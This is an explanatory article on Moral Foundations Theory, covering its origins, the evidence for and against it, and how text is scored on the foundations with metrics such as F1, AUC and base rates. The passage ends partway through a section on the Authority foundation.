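# Moral Foundations Theory and the Measurement of Moral Content in Text

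## What it means to score a text on moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory is a social psychology theory about the kinds of concern behind people's judgments of right and wrong. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others have developed it since. According to the theory, evolution gives everyone an innate basis for morality, which their culture then modifies. The theory also holds that most moral judgments begin as quick intuitions, with reasoning coming afterwards, and that there are several kinds of intuition because our ancestors faced several kinds of recurring social problem. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) compare these kinds of intuition to taste receptors. The world's cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to please tongues with the same few receptors.

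The theory's original list has five of these concerns, called foundations, each with a positive and a negative pole. The pairs are Care and Harm, Fairness and Cheating, Loyalty and Betrayal, Authority and Subversion, and Purity and Degradation. Care is concern for those who suffer, Loyalty is loyalty to one's group, and Authority includes respect for rank, law and tradition. Purity, which many authors call Sanctity, concerns the sacred, the clean and the disgusting. Care and Fairness are called the individualizing foundations, and Loyalty, Authority and Purity are called the binding foundations. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) explains that the individualizing foundations are about protecting individuals, while the binding foundations are about group cohesion and the structure of society.

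Psychologists developed the theory to explain people's moral judgments, but researchers also use its categories to label text. A researcher studying vaccine refusal, for example, may want to know how many of a million tweets appeal to Purity and how many to Care. That is too many tweets to read by hand, so the researcher needs to know whether a faster method can assign the labels a reader would.

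### Five scores or ten

Scoring a text on moral foundations means giving it five numbers, one for each foundation, or ten, one for each pole of each foundation. Each number may be a yes-or-no label or a probability between 0 and 1. In *MoVa*, a collection of datasets and methods for this kind of scoring, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a language model mark each of the five foundations 1 if the text involves it and 0 if it does not.

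A text can be labelled for several of the five foundations or for none. One example Chen and colleagues give their model is a news sentence about a lawsuit over a building project whose backers had broken their promises to revive the neighbourhood. They label it for Fairness (promises and lawsuits), Loyalty (a broken promise is a kind of betrayal) and Authority (a lawsuit appeals to the law). The Authority label is arguably a stretch, and such stretches are common in the field.

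Five scores are easier to produce than ten, but they don't separate a foundation's virtue from its vice. A tweet praising a nurse and a tweet about a beating both get a 1 for Care. With ten scores, the praise counts as Care and the beating as Harm, but each label becomes rarer. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) built a tool that returns all ten scores, then combined them into five for their own study of COVID-19 tweets because several of the virtues and vices rarely appeared.

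"Care" names both a foundation and its positive pole, so a figure for Care can be misread. In one corpus of 3,245 tweets, Fu and Rizoiu count Care in 37.3 percent of the texts as a foundation and in 8.9 percent as a pole. Most of the difference comes from Harm, the foundation's negative pole.

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus is a collection of about 35,000 tweets that trained annotators labelled by hand. One tweet reads, "We don't have a Cop Problem in America. We have a Parenting Problem ...". It is a good test case for any of these methods. Chen and colleagues use it as an example of agreement between the human annotators and the language model, which both labelled it Authority.

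Authority is easy to identify, but they print the verdict for that foundation alone, and the other four are harder. A reader might mark Care because the hashtag is about lives. A reader might also mark Fairness because the tweet takes a side in an argument over whether the police treat people justly, even though the tweet's author never mentions justice. The pole is also unclear. The author demands obedience, which belongs to the positive pole of Authority, but does so because other people's children supposedly break the law, which is Subversion. Two sensible readers could therefore fill in the ten blanks differently.

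Researchers score texts on moral foundations in four ways. People can read the text and mark the foundations they find. A moral dictionary assigns words to foundations, and researchers count how often those words appear, so each "obey" adds to a text's Authority score. A classifier is a model trained on human-labelled texts to predict the labels of new ones. A prompted model is a general-purpose large language model that receives the text with written instructions and has not been trained on labelled examples for the task. Researchers usually judge the other three methods by how well they reproduce human labels.

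### What a score is about

Suppose all four methods give the parenting tweet a 1 for Authority. The score means that the tweet contains wording that readers recognise as an appeal to law and obedience, so it partly reflects the readers as well as the text. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) show a tweet from the same corpus to which four annotators gave conflicting labels, and they object to reducing such votes to a single "ground truth".

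The tweet alone doesn't show that the person who wrote it values authority. They may, but people also write such things because they are annoyed by a protest or want to please their followers, and some post a slogan to mock it. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* that some moral concerns show in language more readily than others, so a person who never writes about Purity may still care about it a good deal.

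Researchers do infer people's values from their writing, usually by pooling many texts from each person. Fu and Rizoiu built a moral profile for each Twitter user from the scores of that user's tweets, using only tweets in the top tenth for moral intensity. The tweets were all about COVID-19 and came from about three weeks in March and April 2020. The resulting profile describes how someone wrote in public about one subject when they were at their most moralistic. This is useful, but treating it as a description of the person's values requires further argument. Pooling does help with the scoring tool's errors. Chen and colleagues consider aggregate results more reliable than the output for any single text, and they warn against using their tool to judge individuals by what they write.

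A moral foundations score does not measure whether a text is morally right. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative", and the people who build the scoring tools have kept to that. Chen and colleagues score whether a foundation is relevant to a text and leave judgments of vice or virtue to humans. Fu and Rizoiu likewise deny that their model can determine whether a person or a viewpoint is right. The parenting tweet gets its Authority label whether or not America has a parenting problem. The names of the negative poles make it easy to mistake a score for a moral judgment, but a newspaper with a high Harm score is one that writes a lot about cruelty, quite possibly to condemn it.

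### Precision, recall and F1

For example, human readers might judge that 20 of 100 texts express Care. A tool might flag 25 of the 100 texts as Care, 15 of them correctly.

| | Expresses Care | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are right: 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the true Care texts that the tool found: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

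F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

This kind of average is close to the lower of the two numbers. A tool that flags almost nothing, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18.

Which error matters more depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants good examples of Care to quote needs precision. One who wants to know how common Care is can tolerate both kinds of error if they cancel out, and here they partly do, since the tool reports 25 percent and the true figure is 20. The estimate becomes misleading when one kind of error greatly outnumbers the other. Skórski (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that prompted models had low recall, missing much of the moral content in tweets and Reddit posts even after work on the prompts. A study that simply counted such a model's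 flags could make a population look less moralistic than it is.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, becomes more misleading the rarer a label is. In the worked case, accuracy is 85 out of 100, but a program that never flags anything would score 80 without finding any Care. Ren and colleagues count every annotator's vote in the Twitter corpus separately and find Purity in 9.3 percent of them, so a program that always answered "no Purity" would agree with the annotators about 91 percent of the time. They report F1 scores for this reason.

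### Base rates

The base rate of a label is the share of texts that truly carry it, and few scores in this field can be interpreted without it. The table gives the rates that Chen and colleagues report for three large corpora, in percent of texts. The last two columns show the poles separately, using Fu and Rizoiu's counts from their corpus of 3,245 tweets. That corpus comes from research on hate speech, so its content is grim.

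| Foundation | Twitter | News | Reddit | Positive pole | Negative pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Fairness | 35.9 | 24.2 | 29.5 | 13.5 | 24.4 |
| Loyalty | 31.1 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| Authority | 33.4 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Purity | 22.3 | 19.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 11.3 |

These base rates depend on which texts researchers choose and how they count the labels. Researchers picked the topics in the Twitter corpus because people moralise about them. Care has a base rate of 40.6 percent in that corpus if one counts tweets that carry the label, and 20.4 percent if one counts individual annotators' votes, as Ren and colleagues do. The two figures differ because a tweet can carry a label that some of its annotators did not give it.

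A label's base rate provides a minimum standard for judging F1. Chen and colleagues show that if a program assigns a label at random, exactly as often as the label occurs, its precision, recall and F1 all equal the base rate. In the worked case, random guessing would get an F1 of 0.20, far below the tool's 0.67.

An even simpler strategy, flagging every text, scores better. Recall is then perfect and precision equals the base rate, so with 20 Care texts in 100 the F1 is 0.33. With the Twitter rates from the table, flagging every tweet for all five foundations gives an average F1 of about 0.49. Fu and Rizoiu report 0.47 on that corpus for Qwen-32B-Instruct, an open language model that they prompted without any training for the task. If their test tweets have roughly the same base rates as the whole corpus, flagging every tweet would have scored slightly higher than the model.

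### AUC

Another measure shows that the Qwen model had learned something about morality. Most tools produce a graded score, which a cut-off turns into a yes or no. (A prompted model that answers 1 or 0 can also yield a graded score, taken from the probability it assigned to each answer.) Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision, so F1 depends on the cut-off. For each label, Fu and Rizoiu choose the cut-off that works best on a separate set of texts, then keep it fixed for the test.

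AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random text with the label than to a random text without it. With 20 Care texts and 80 others, there are 1,600 ways to pair a Care text with another text, and an AUC of 0.84 means the tool ranks 1,344 of these pairs correctly (a tie counts as half). Guessing gets 0.5, and so does a program that gives every text the same score. The Qwen model got 0.64 on the Twitter corpus, so it can tell moral texts apart to some extent, though not well.

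AUC's weakness is that it does not account for how rare a label is. Suppose the tool from the worked case is applied to a new collection of 1,600 texts, of which only 80 express Care. It still finds three quarters of the Care texts and wrongly flags one in eight of the rest, so it finds 60 of the 80 but also flags 190 texts that do not express Care. Precision drops from 0.60 to 0.24, while recall is unchanged and AUC can stay the same.

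Fu and Rizoiu had three people label 100 of their COVID-19 tweets without seeing the tool's predictions. Measured against the majority vote, the tool had an average AUC of 0.84 across the labels. Its average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked texts are correct as one moves down the list, was only 0.56. They advise caution with the estimates for rare labels, and most labels are rare when texts are given ten scores instead of five.

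## Where the foundations come from

The five categories came out of an argument over how many kinds of moral concern people have. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, thought there was only one, justice. He gave people short dilemmas and asked what the person in them should do. In the most famous, a man called Heinz can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug from a pharmacy. Kohlberg focused on the reasons people gave and sorted them into six stages of moral development.

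In Kohlberg's account, children advance as they practise seeing things from other people's points of view, which teaches them when a rule or custom is fair. Around stage four, they come to respect authority and value their group. Graham and colleagues call this "an unfortunate way-station" in Kohlberg's scheme, because in the last two stages authority and loyalty matter only to the extent that they promote justice.

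Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that girls and women also develop an ethic of care that does not derive from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. Elliot Turiel defined morality as a matter of justice, rights and welfare, and classed rules about dress or table manners as social conventions. He distinguished the two by whether people think a rule holds everywhere. Children say that hitting is wrong in any country, but that wearing jeans to school is wrong only if the school requires a uniform. If Turiel is right, Care and Fairness are moral concerns, and a tool that scores Loyalty, Authority and Purity mostly measures social convention.

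The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this picture of morality reflected the secular West. In 1987 he and two colleagues compared Americans with Brahmins and low-caste people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. The Indians treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as binding on everyone, while the Americans saw some of them as conventions. Shweder later proposed that people talk about morality in three ways, which cultures use to different degrees. The ethics of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community concerns duty, respect and obedience within a social order, and the ethics of divinity concerns purity, sin and pollution.

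Turiel and colleagues reasonably replied that Shweder's Indian and American participants might both condemn harm and merely disagree about the facts. One of Shweder's examples was a widow who eats fish, which custom in Bhubaneswar forbids. People there believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that the widow would act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit. They therefore thought the act had a victim, while the Americans thought it was harmless. To test this explanation, researchers needed acts that people find offensive but agree hurt nobody.

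### Harmless offences in Brazil and Philadelphia

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote stories to fit that description. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and the richer Porto Alegre. Each city had four groups of 30: adults and children of high and low socioeconomic status. The high-status adults were university students.

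In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. In others, a son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave, a family eats its dog after a car kills it, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

After each story the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the person, and whether someone should stop or punish the actor. Last, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether either had a bad custom. Anyone who said yes was treating the act as wrong everywhere, which is Turiel's own criterion for a moral judgment.

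The table shows the average percentage of the five stories for which the adults gave each answer. The last column excludes cases where the person saw some harm or was not bothered.

| Adults | Saw some harm | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere (harmless, offensive cases only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, students | 41 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 51 | 64 | 79 |
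| Porto Alegre, students | 35 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, students | 28 | 14 | 10 |

Low-status adults in every city condemned most of the acts as universally wrong, but the students did not. Beliefs about harm don't explain the gap, since the groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw, and the gap remains in the last column. Squeamishness doesn't explain it either. The Philadelphia students said the acts would bother them in 65 percent of cases, slightly more than the low-status adults in either Brazilian city, yet they were the most permissive group. Ten percent of them would have stopped or punished the family that ate its dog, compared with 80 percent of the low-status adults recruited outside a McDonald's in the neighbourhood around the university.

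Haidt and colleagues had also expected differences between the cities, but these were weak among adults. Class mattered much more, but it was confounded with other differences. In Philadelphia all the high-status participants were white and all the low-status ones were Black, and the groups also differed in schooling and religion. Race can't be the whole explanation, because everyone in Porto Alegre was white and the class gap there was still 35 points.

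*Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019), a philosophical critique of the experiment, focuses on the wording of the harm question. Interviewers asked "Is anyone hurt" after starting with a story in which a girl hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing, so people may have thought only of injuries to individuals. Someone who believed that the act harmed God or the community, or who felt harmed by having to picture it, could still have answered no.

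The objection is fair, though some of the answers weaken it. A few adults named the country as the victim in the flag story, or the mother's spirit as the victim of the broken promise, and some said the flag itself was harmed, so the question didn't prevent such answers. But nobody knows how many more people would have given them if the question had mentioned God or the community, so the study can't rule out that everyone was condemning harm in some very broad sense.

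At most, the experiment supports the claim that morality extends beyond harm; it doesn't yield five categories. When Haidt and colleagues sorted people's reasons by Shweder's three ethics, divinity accounted for 12 percent of the adults' reasons and 5 percent of the children's, and it was common only for the chicken story. Purity, the foundation closest to divinity, rarely appeared in people's reasons, even though three of the five stories were meant to disgust them.

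### Feelings first, reasons afterwards

Haidt came to think that people's stated reasons were a poor guide to their judgments. In the interviews, people with strong convictions often struggled to defend them. One child condemned the woman with the flag, suggesting hesitantly that the flag might clog the drain. Haidt later called it moral dumbfounding when a person is sure that an act is wrong but cannot find a sound reason why.

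In 2001 Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which a moral judgment usually starts as a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, without any awareness of having reasoned towards it. Reasoning mostly comes later, when other people want an explanation, and serves to defend the judgment. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) apply this model to Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma. They argue that most people decide within a second or two, and that a psychologist who studies their arguments is studying "the rational tail that got wagged by the emotional dog".

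The 1993 interviews offer some support. In the groups that mostly condemned the harmless acts, people's verdicts on whether an act was universally wrong matched whether it bothered them in 70 percent of cases, and matched whether they saw harm in it in 56 percent. In the permissive groups, verdicts matched perceived harm more often (66 percent) than whether the act bothered them (55 percent). These are only correlations, and Haidt and colleagues concede that the permissive groups may have reasoned from harm or may have cited it afterwards.

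The developmental psychologist Darcia Narvaez accepts that much moral judgment is intuitive, but criticizes intuitionists for relying on the snap reactions of novices. Expertise often begins as deliberate thought and becomes automatic with practice, so an adult's intuition may come from earlier reasoning. Graham and colleagues grant that they paid too little attention to how moral judgment improves with experience.

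### From four intuitive ethics to five foundations

If moral judgments begin as intuitions, a theory has to explain why the intuitions cluster around certain topics. Haidt and Joseph looked for these topics in five works by other scholars. Two described human universals, two (one of them Shweder's) described how values vary between cultures, and one, by the primatologist Frans de Waal, described the building blocks of morality in other primates. Haidt and Joseph listed the situations that, according to these works, people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and gave each situation one vote for every work that included it. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy, the forerunners of Care, Fairness and Authority, got all five votes.

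Haidt and Joseph added purity, their fourth "intuitive ethic", on a different basis. They drew on their own and other people's research, pointing to the many rules about food, sex, menstruation and corpses in Judaism, Hinduism, Islam and other traditions.

Haidt and Joseph begin their explanation of each foundation with a problem that our ancestors faced for a very long time. Human children stay helpless for years, for example, and mothers who were good at noticing signs of distress raised more surviving children. Evolution can solve such a problem by making some lessons easy to learn, without building in finished knowledge. People are born with few fears, but they learn to fear snakes much more easily than flowers. Haidt and Joseph think that some moral reactions are also easier to learn than others.

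Haidt and Joseph then propose that this preparedness takes the form of modules, small pieces of mental machinery that each respond quickly and automatically to a particular kind of event. They say these modules supply "little more than flashes of affect", meaning brief feelings of approval or disapproval. A module can also respond to things it did not evolve for. The suffering module evolved to detect distress in one's own child, but baby seals and cartoon characters set it off too.

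Culture develops flashes of feeling, such as sympathy, into virtues, such as kindness. Children hear stories about cruel people, feel for the victims, and gradually learn what their own society counts as kind. Haidt and Joseph suggest that people also use these flashes to teach racism, by arousing disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating.

One virtue word can rest on several different intuitions, which makes moral content in text harder to score. Haidt and Joseph connect honour with reciprocity when it means integrity, with hierarchy when it means chivalry, and with purity when it means chastity. A reader has to work out from the context which foundation the writer is appealing to, and a program that counts words can't use context this way.

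Loyalty, another of their examples, had no module of its own in 2004. Haidt and Joseph wrote that loyalty to friends rests on reciprocity and loyalty to a chief on hierarchy. They mentioned an "ingroup" module only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) lists ingroup loyalty as a foundation beside authority and purity. Graham and colleagues later wrote that the 2004 article had identified five candidates, which slightly simplifies the history. Someone labelling texts by the 2004 scheme would have divided many of today's Loyalty texts between Fairness and Authority.

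### What counts as a foundation

Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, the product of reading five books and articles. Graham and colleagues answered in 2013 with five criteria, and used Fairness to illustrate them:

1. People commonly judge third parties by it. They gossip about cheats and freeloaders even when the cheating did not affect them.
2. Violations set off quick, automatic feelings. When one child gets less than another, the disappointment often shows on the child's face within a second.
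3. The concern is widespread across cultures. Hunter-gatherers carry extra weight, because their way of life may resemble that of our ancestors.
4. There is evidence that people are innately prepared for it, such as signs of the concern in other primates or in infants.
5. An evolutionary theory explains how it benefited those who had it. For Fairness this is Robert Trivers's 1971 theory of reciprocal altruism, in which individuals gain by returning favours and punishing cheats.

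A candidate foundation must also be distinct from those already on the list. Graham and colleagues exclude equality because they think the existing foundations account for it.

Purity does worst on these criteria. Graham and colleagues knew of no evidence for it in infants or in other primates. They presume it evolved most recently, perhaps alongside religion in the last one or two hundred thousand years. They also point to children's games about "cooties", an imaginary contagion, which emerge around age seven or eight without encouragement from adults. But children could have learned about contagion by that age. Authority also lacked evidence from infants, and researchers disputed the experiments on fairness in other primates.

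All five foundations stayed on the list. Graham and colleagues modelled their criteria on Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions, which allow for clearer and less clear cases, and they judge their own foundations just as leniently. However, they ask anyone who proposes a new foundation to show that it meets all five criteria, which Purity had not done.

### What "innate" means

Graham and colleagues define innate as "organized in advance of experience", a phrase they take from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus compares the mind to a book that nature drafts and experience revises, so a trait can be innate and still change a great deal.

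A 1988 experiment with young rhesus monkeys shows what this means. The monkeys had no fear of snakes at first. Some watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake, and others watched an adult reacting with fear to plastic flowers. The first group learned to fear the snake after a single viewing, while the flower video had no effect. The monkeys had to learn their fear, but they were predisposed to learn to fear snakes much more easily than flowers.

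Graham and colleagues expect moral learning to work in the same way. They think children would probably learn revenge easily from role models who get angry when treated unfairly, but would learn much less from twenty years of Sunday lessons about loving one's enemies. The claim is plausible and testable, but they cite no experiment that compares the two.

Moral Foundations Theory defines "innate" in a way that allows a foundation to be innate yet barely visible in some adults. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders and gods until deference becomes automatic, while a girl in a secular American household may grow up with no particular sense of rank. According to the theory, both began with the same Authority foundation, but only the first girl's upbringing developed it. This is a sensible view of human development, but it makes the claim that a foundation is innate hard to refute.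 A single society without much deference doesn't count against the claim, and critics would have to show that the concern was missing from most societies.

### The dispute over biology

The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued in 2011 that a theory of innate morality should at least fit the evidence from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, and that without such evidence it is "hand waving". They did not think Haidt's modules matched what neuroscientists know about how the brain is organised and develops.

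Haidt and Joseph replied with a more detailed account of moral modules, and in 2013 Graham and colleagues continued the defence. They accept developmental psychology as a fair test but refuse to name genes or brain circuits. They point out that the genes then linked to height explained only a small part of the variation between people, and that culture shapes loyalty far more than it shapes height. They argue that psychologists could not call anything innate if they first had to identify the genes for it. They prefer evidence from infants, who like puppets that help others and dislike puppets that harm others before anyone could have taught them much about morality.

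This answers the demand for genes well, but it does less to support the modules, which Graham and colleagues then make optional. They write that a reader can accept the theory without accepting modularity or any particular view of the brain, as long as the reader accepts that evolution produced a first draft of the moral mind. The 2004 version of the theory relied on modules for much of its explanation, so making them optional is a real retreat, and probably a wise one.

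The remaining claim is that people start life readier to learn some moral concerns than others. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, describes several accounts of how moral learning might work. In associative accounts, a child who connects hitting with the victim's screams comes to feel bad about hitting. Nativists think association cannot explain all moral learning, and propose that people also have an innate faculty dedicated to acquiring morality.

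Statistical accounts attribute more to general-purpose learning. On these accounts, children infer rules from examples and favour the narrowest rule that fits them. Nichols notes that people in parts of south India may marry the child of their mother's brother but not the child of their mother's sister. A child who hears people condemn only marriages between the children of two sisters could learn this narrow rule without innate knowledge of cousins.

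On every account, learning has to start from something. Newborns cry more when they hear a recording of another newborn crying than when they hear an older baby's cry, a synthetic cry or equally loud noise. In another experiment, most rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than pull a chain that brought them food but gave another monkey an electric shock. Nichols leaves open whether the starting points in humans are innate or learned.

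These findings fit Care well, but they are not evidence about Purity or Loyalty. One could accept that sensitivity to suffering appears early and still hold that cultures teach most of the rest. Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate?*, agrees with Haidt that moral norms rest on emotions, but regards morality as a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes. The evidence for an innate basis is much stronger for some of the five foundations than for others, as Graham and colleagues' own survey also shows.

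### Whether text labels need the innateness claim

Graham and colleagues write that they would have to abandon the theory if psychologists disproved any of its main claims, including innateness. But the text labels would not have to change. If researchers showed that children learn respect for authority entirely from their parents, readers would still recognise an appeal to obedience in the tweet about America's "Parenting Problem". Classifiers trained on those readers' labels would make the same predictions, with the same F1 scores.

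Haidt was labelling moral language before the theory existed. In the 1993 study, he and his colleagues sorted 1,620 reasons people had given for their verdicts into Shweder's three ethics, with a further category for bare statements such as "it's wrong to eat your dog". The sorting didn't require a view about evolution. A second coder agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect).

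Text scoring arguably fits Shweder's ethics better than Haidt's foundations. Shweder classified the ways people talk about morality, whereas the foundations are meant to be sources of intuition. In the social intuitionist model, people talk about a moral judgment after making it, often to defend a judgment they reached on other grounds. For example, someone disgusted by a sexual practice may post a warning about its health risks. A reader would correctly label the post Care, even though concern for other people's health did not motivate it. Haidt and colleagues warned in 1993 that references to harm can be "red herrings".

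Whether the foundations are innate matters when researchers apply them to texts from a new culture. If all people share five starting points, researchers have some reason to expect the same five concerns in Brazilian sermons and Indian newspapers, even if culture has developed some and neglected others. If people learn their moral concerns from those around them, the same five may still appear, but because nothing guarantees it, researchers would have to ask local readers what moral concerns they find in the texts and whether the five labels leave any out.

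## The five foundations and their two poles

To label a text for Care or Loyalty, a reader needs to know what the word covers. One kind of definition is evolutionary. In Graham and colleagues' terms, a foundation's original triggers are the events it evolved to detect, and its current triggers are the things that set it off today.

Annotators work from a second kind of definition, the coding manual. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) includes the manual its annotators used, and *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) revised it to label 16,123 Reddit comments. In both manuals, the positive pole of a foundation is a concern about what people should do, and the negative pole is a concern about what they should not do. The manuals overlap heavily but differ on a few points that can change a label.

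### Care and Harm

The original trigger of Care is one's own child in distress. Current triggers include stuffed animals and newspaper stories about adults suffering far away. People feel compassion for the victim, often along with anger at whoever caused the suffering. They also develop words such as "kind" and "cruel" to describe how others treat the vulnerable.

Hoover and colleagues define the positive pole of the care/harm foundation as concern with caring for others and the negative pole as concern with not harming them. Trager and colleagues add that the harm can be emotional or physical, and they list meanness as a vice alongside violence and abuse. A tweet asking people to "watch for frightened lost injured pets" expresses the positive pole. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* provides good examples of the negative pole in its vignettes, one-sentence scenes of somebody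 behaving badly that participants were asked to judge. In one, a zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to get it to entertain his customers. In another, a woman comments out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans.

Care is hard to tell from Fairness when an injury is also an injustice. Suppose a hospital treats rich patients at once and leaves poor ones waiting in pain. There would be a Fairness complaint about the queue-jumping even if nobody were in pain, and a Care complaint about the suffering even if everyone waited equally long. An article that describes both the pain and the queue-jumping should get both labels, which the manuals allow. A post that only compares waiting times should probably get Cheating alone, since Hoover and colleagues train annotators to rely mainly on what a text makes explicit.

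Annotators don't always draw the line there. One tweet called #AllLivesMatter "a convenient way to dismiss oppression and inequality". The Twitter annotators labelled it Cheating and also Harm, presumably because oppression hurts people. Trager and colleagues reprint the tweet with a single new label, Inequality. They had revised the Fairness foundation but not Care, so the revision didn't require them to drop Harm.

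Single words can also fall under more than one foundation. Hoover and colleagues put exploiting others under Fairness, while Trager and colleagues give "exploit" as an example of a Care word. Trager and colleagues also list "fairly" as an Equality word, but say that a sentence about treating every person fairly uses it in "a Care sense".

### Fairness and Cheating

According to the theory, fairness evolved because it was advantageous to return favours and punish cheats. The original triggers were cheating and cooperation by one's own partners. Today people also get angry at a vending machine that keeps their money. Gratitude and guilt also belong to this foundation, and its virtues are fairness, justice and trustworthiness.

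Anger is a poor clue to which foundation a text draws on, because Graham and colleagues list it for both Care and Fairness, and list rage at traitors for Loyalty. An annotator who sees anger in a tweet still has to find out what the writer is angry about.

In the Twitter manual, the positive pole of Fairness covers fairness and equality, and the negative pole covers cheating and exploitation. The Reddit manual, by Trager and colleagues, splits Fairness into Equality, for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and Proportionality, for people getting what their effort or talent deserves. Researchers who need five foundations have to merge the two again. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, where they trained their Mformer classifier on both corpora and on news articles.

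Another tweet, "I'm rooting for equality", clearly illustrates the positive pole. A vignette about a boy who skips to the front of the line because his friend works there illustrates Cheating. One retweet shares a CNN report that crowds were chanting "No justice, no peace" after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died in police custody in Baltimore. It is harder to label because CNN was reporting other people's moral demand. The Twitter annotators had marked it as non-moral, but Trager and colleagues relabelled it Proportionality. They tell annotators to treat a retweet as an endorsement, which may explain part of the change.

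Infidelity can fall under Fairness or Loyalty. Graham and colleagues list marital fidelity as a current trigger of Fairness, which makes sense if a marriage is a partnership in which one side can cheat. But Trager and colleagues list cheating as a vice of Loyalty, next to abandonment and treason. The choice matters for their corpus because about 1,350 of the comments come from a relationship advice forum. A reasonable rule is to choose the foundation by what the writer complains about. "I kept my promises and he didn't" fits Fairness because it is about a broken bargain, while "He walked out on his family" fits Loyalty because it is about deserting a group.

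### Loyalty and Betrayal

Chimpanzee troops compete for territory, and coalitions within a troop compete for rank. Graham and colleagues think this competition became far more decisive once humans had language, weapons and tribal markers, and that people who easily formed cohesive groups won more often. The original trigger for the loyalty/betrayal foundation is a threat or challenge to the group. They cite the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which Muzafer Sherif and colleagues set two groups of boys against each other at a summer camp and later reconciled them. Current triggers include nations, sports teams and brands. The typical emotions are pride in the group and rage at traitors, and the virtues include patriotism and self-sacrifice.

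In their Twitter manual, Hoover and colleagues define Loyalty as putting one's in-group first and its negative pole as betraying or abandoning the group. Trager and colleagues' Reddit manual includes competition with out-groups in the definition, so a football chant about crushing the visitors fits it better. Their example of Loyalty in speech is "I will never leave your side." In a vignette for Betrayal, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans. A betrayal scene works best when readers recognise the group as their own, and the researchers studying pro-choice and pro-life women made him the Polish ambassador in Germany when they translated the vignette.

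Loyalty is most easily confused with Authority. In another vignette, a head cheerleader boos her high school's team during a homecoming game. The scene was meant as a violation of Loyalty, but Mformer classified it as Authority. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a mistake and report that Mformer classified other Loyalty vignettes the same way. On the vignettes, Mformer's AUC was 0.75 for Loyalty and 0.95 for Authority.

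Mformer's answer is easier to defend than it looks, because the Twitter manual puts "betray" at the negative pole of both foundations. Betraying one's in-group is Betrayal, and betraying "your role" is Subversion. A head cheerleader who boos is betraying a role, and the ambassador holds an office as well. The manual also splits "rebel" by whether someone rebels against the in-group or against authority.

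The cheerleader still seems disloyal because she lets down her school, but she disobeys no one above her. If the coach had told her to stop and she had carried on, she would also have violated Authority. An ordinary pupil who booed would have no role to betray but would still have turned on the school's own team. Loyalty concerns what members owe their group, while Authority concerns what people owe those above or below them. Someone who holds an official position in a group can violate both with one act.

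### Authority and Subversion

Many primates live in dominance hierarchies, where an animal does better if it can tell who ranks above and below it. Graham and colleagues list signs of high and low rank as the original triggers. Haidt and Joseph had named more specific ones in 2004, namely physical size and strength, domination, and protection. The current triggers are bosses, respected professionals, courts and police departments, and Haidt and Joseph add gods. The typical emotions are respect and fear, and the virtues are obedience and deference.

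Authority also involves duties for those at the top. Haidt and Joseph argue that animals who could not "handle the perks of power gracefully" did worse than those who could, and both manuals list leadership as a virtue. A text that praises a captain for taking responsibility can therefore express Authority even if nobody in it obeys an order.

Hoover and colleagues define the positive pole of the authority foundation as submitting to authority and tradition, and the negative pole as subverting them. Trager and colleagues describe the positive pole as deference towards "legitimate authorities and high-status individuals", and they count resenting hierarchy as a vice. Their negative pole is broader, because a person can resent a boss without subverting anything. They took about 1,770 comments from r/antiwork, a forum where resentment of bosses is common, so the difference could affect quite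 a few labels.

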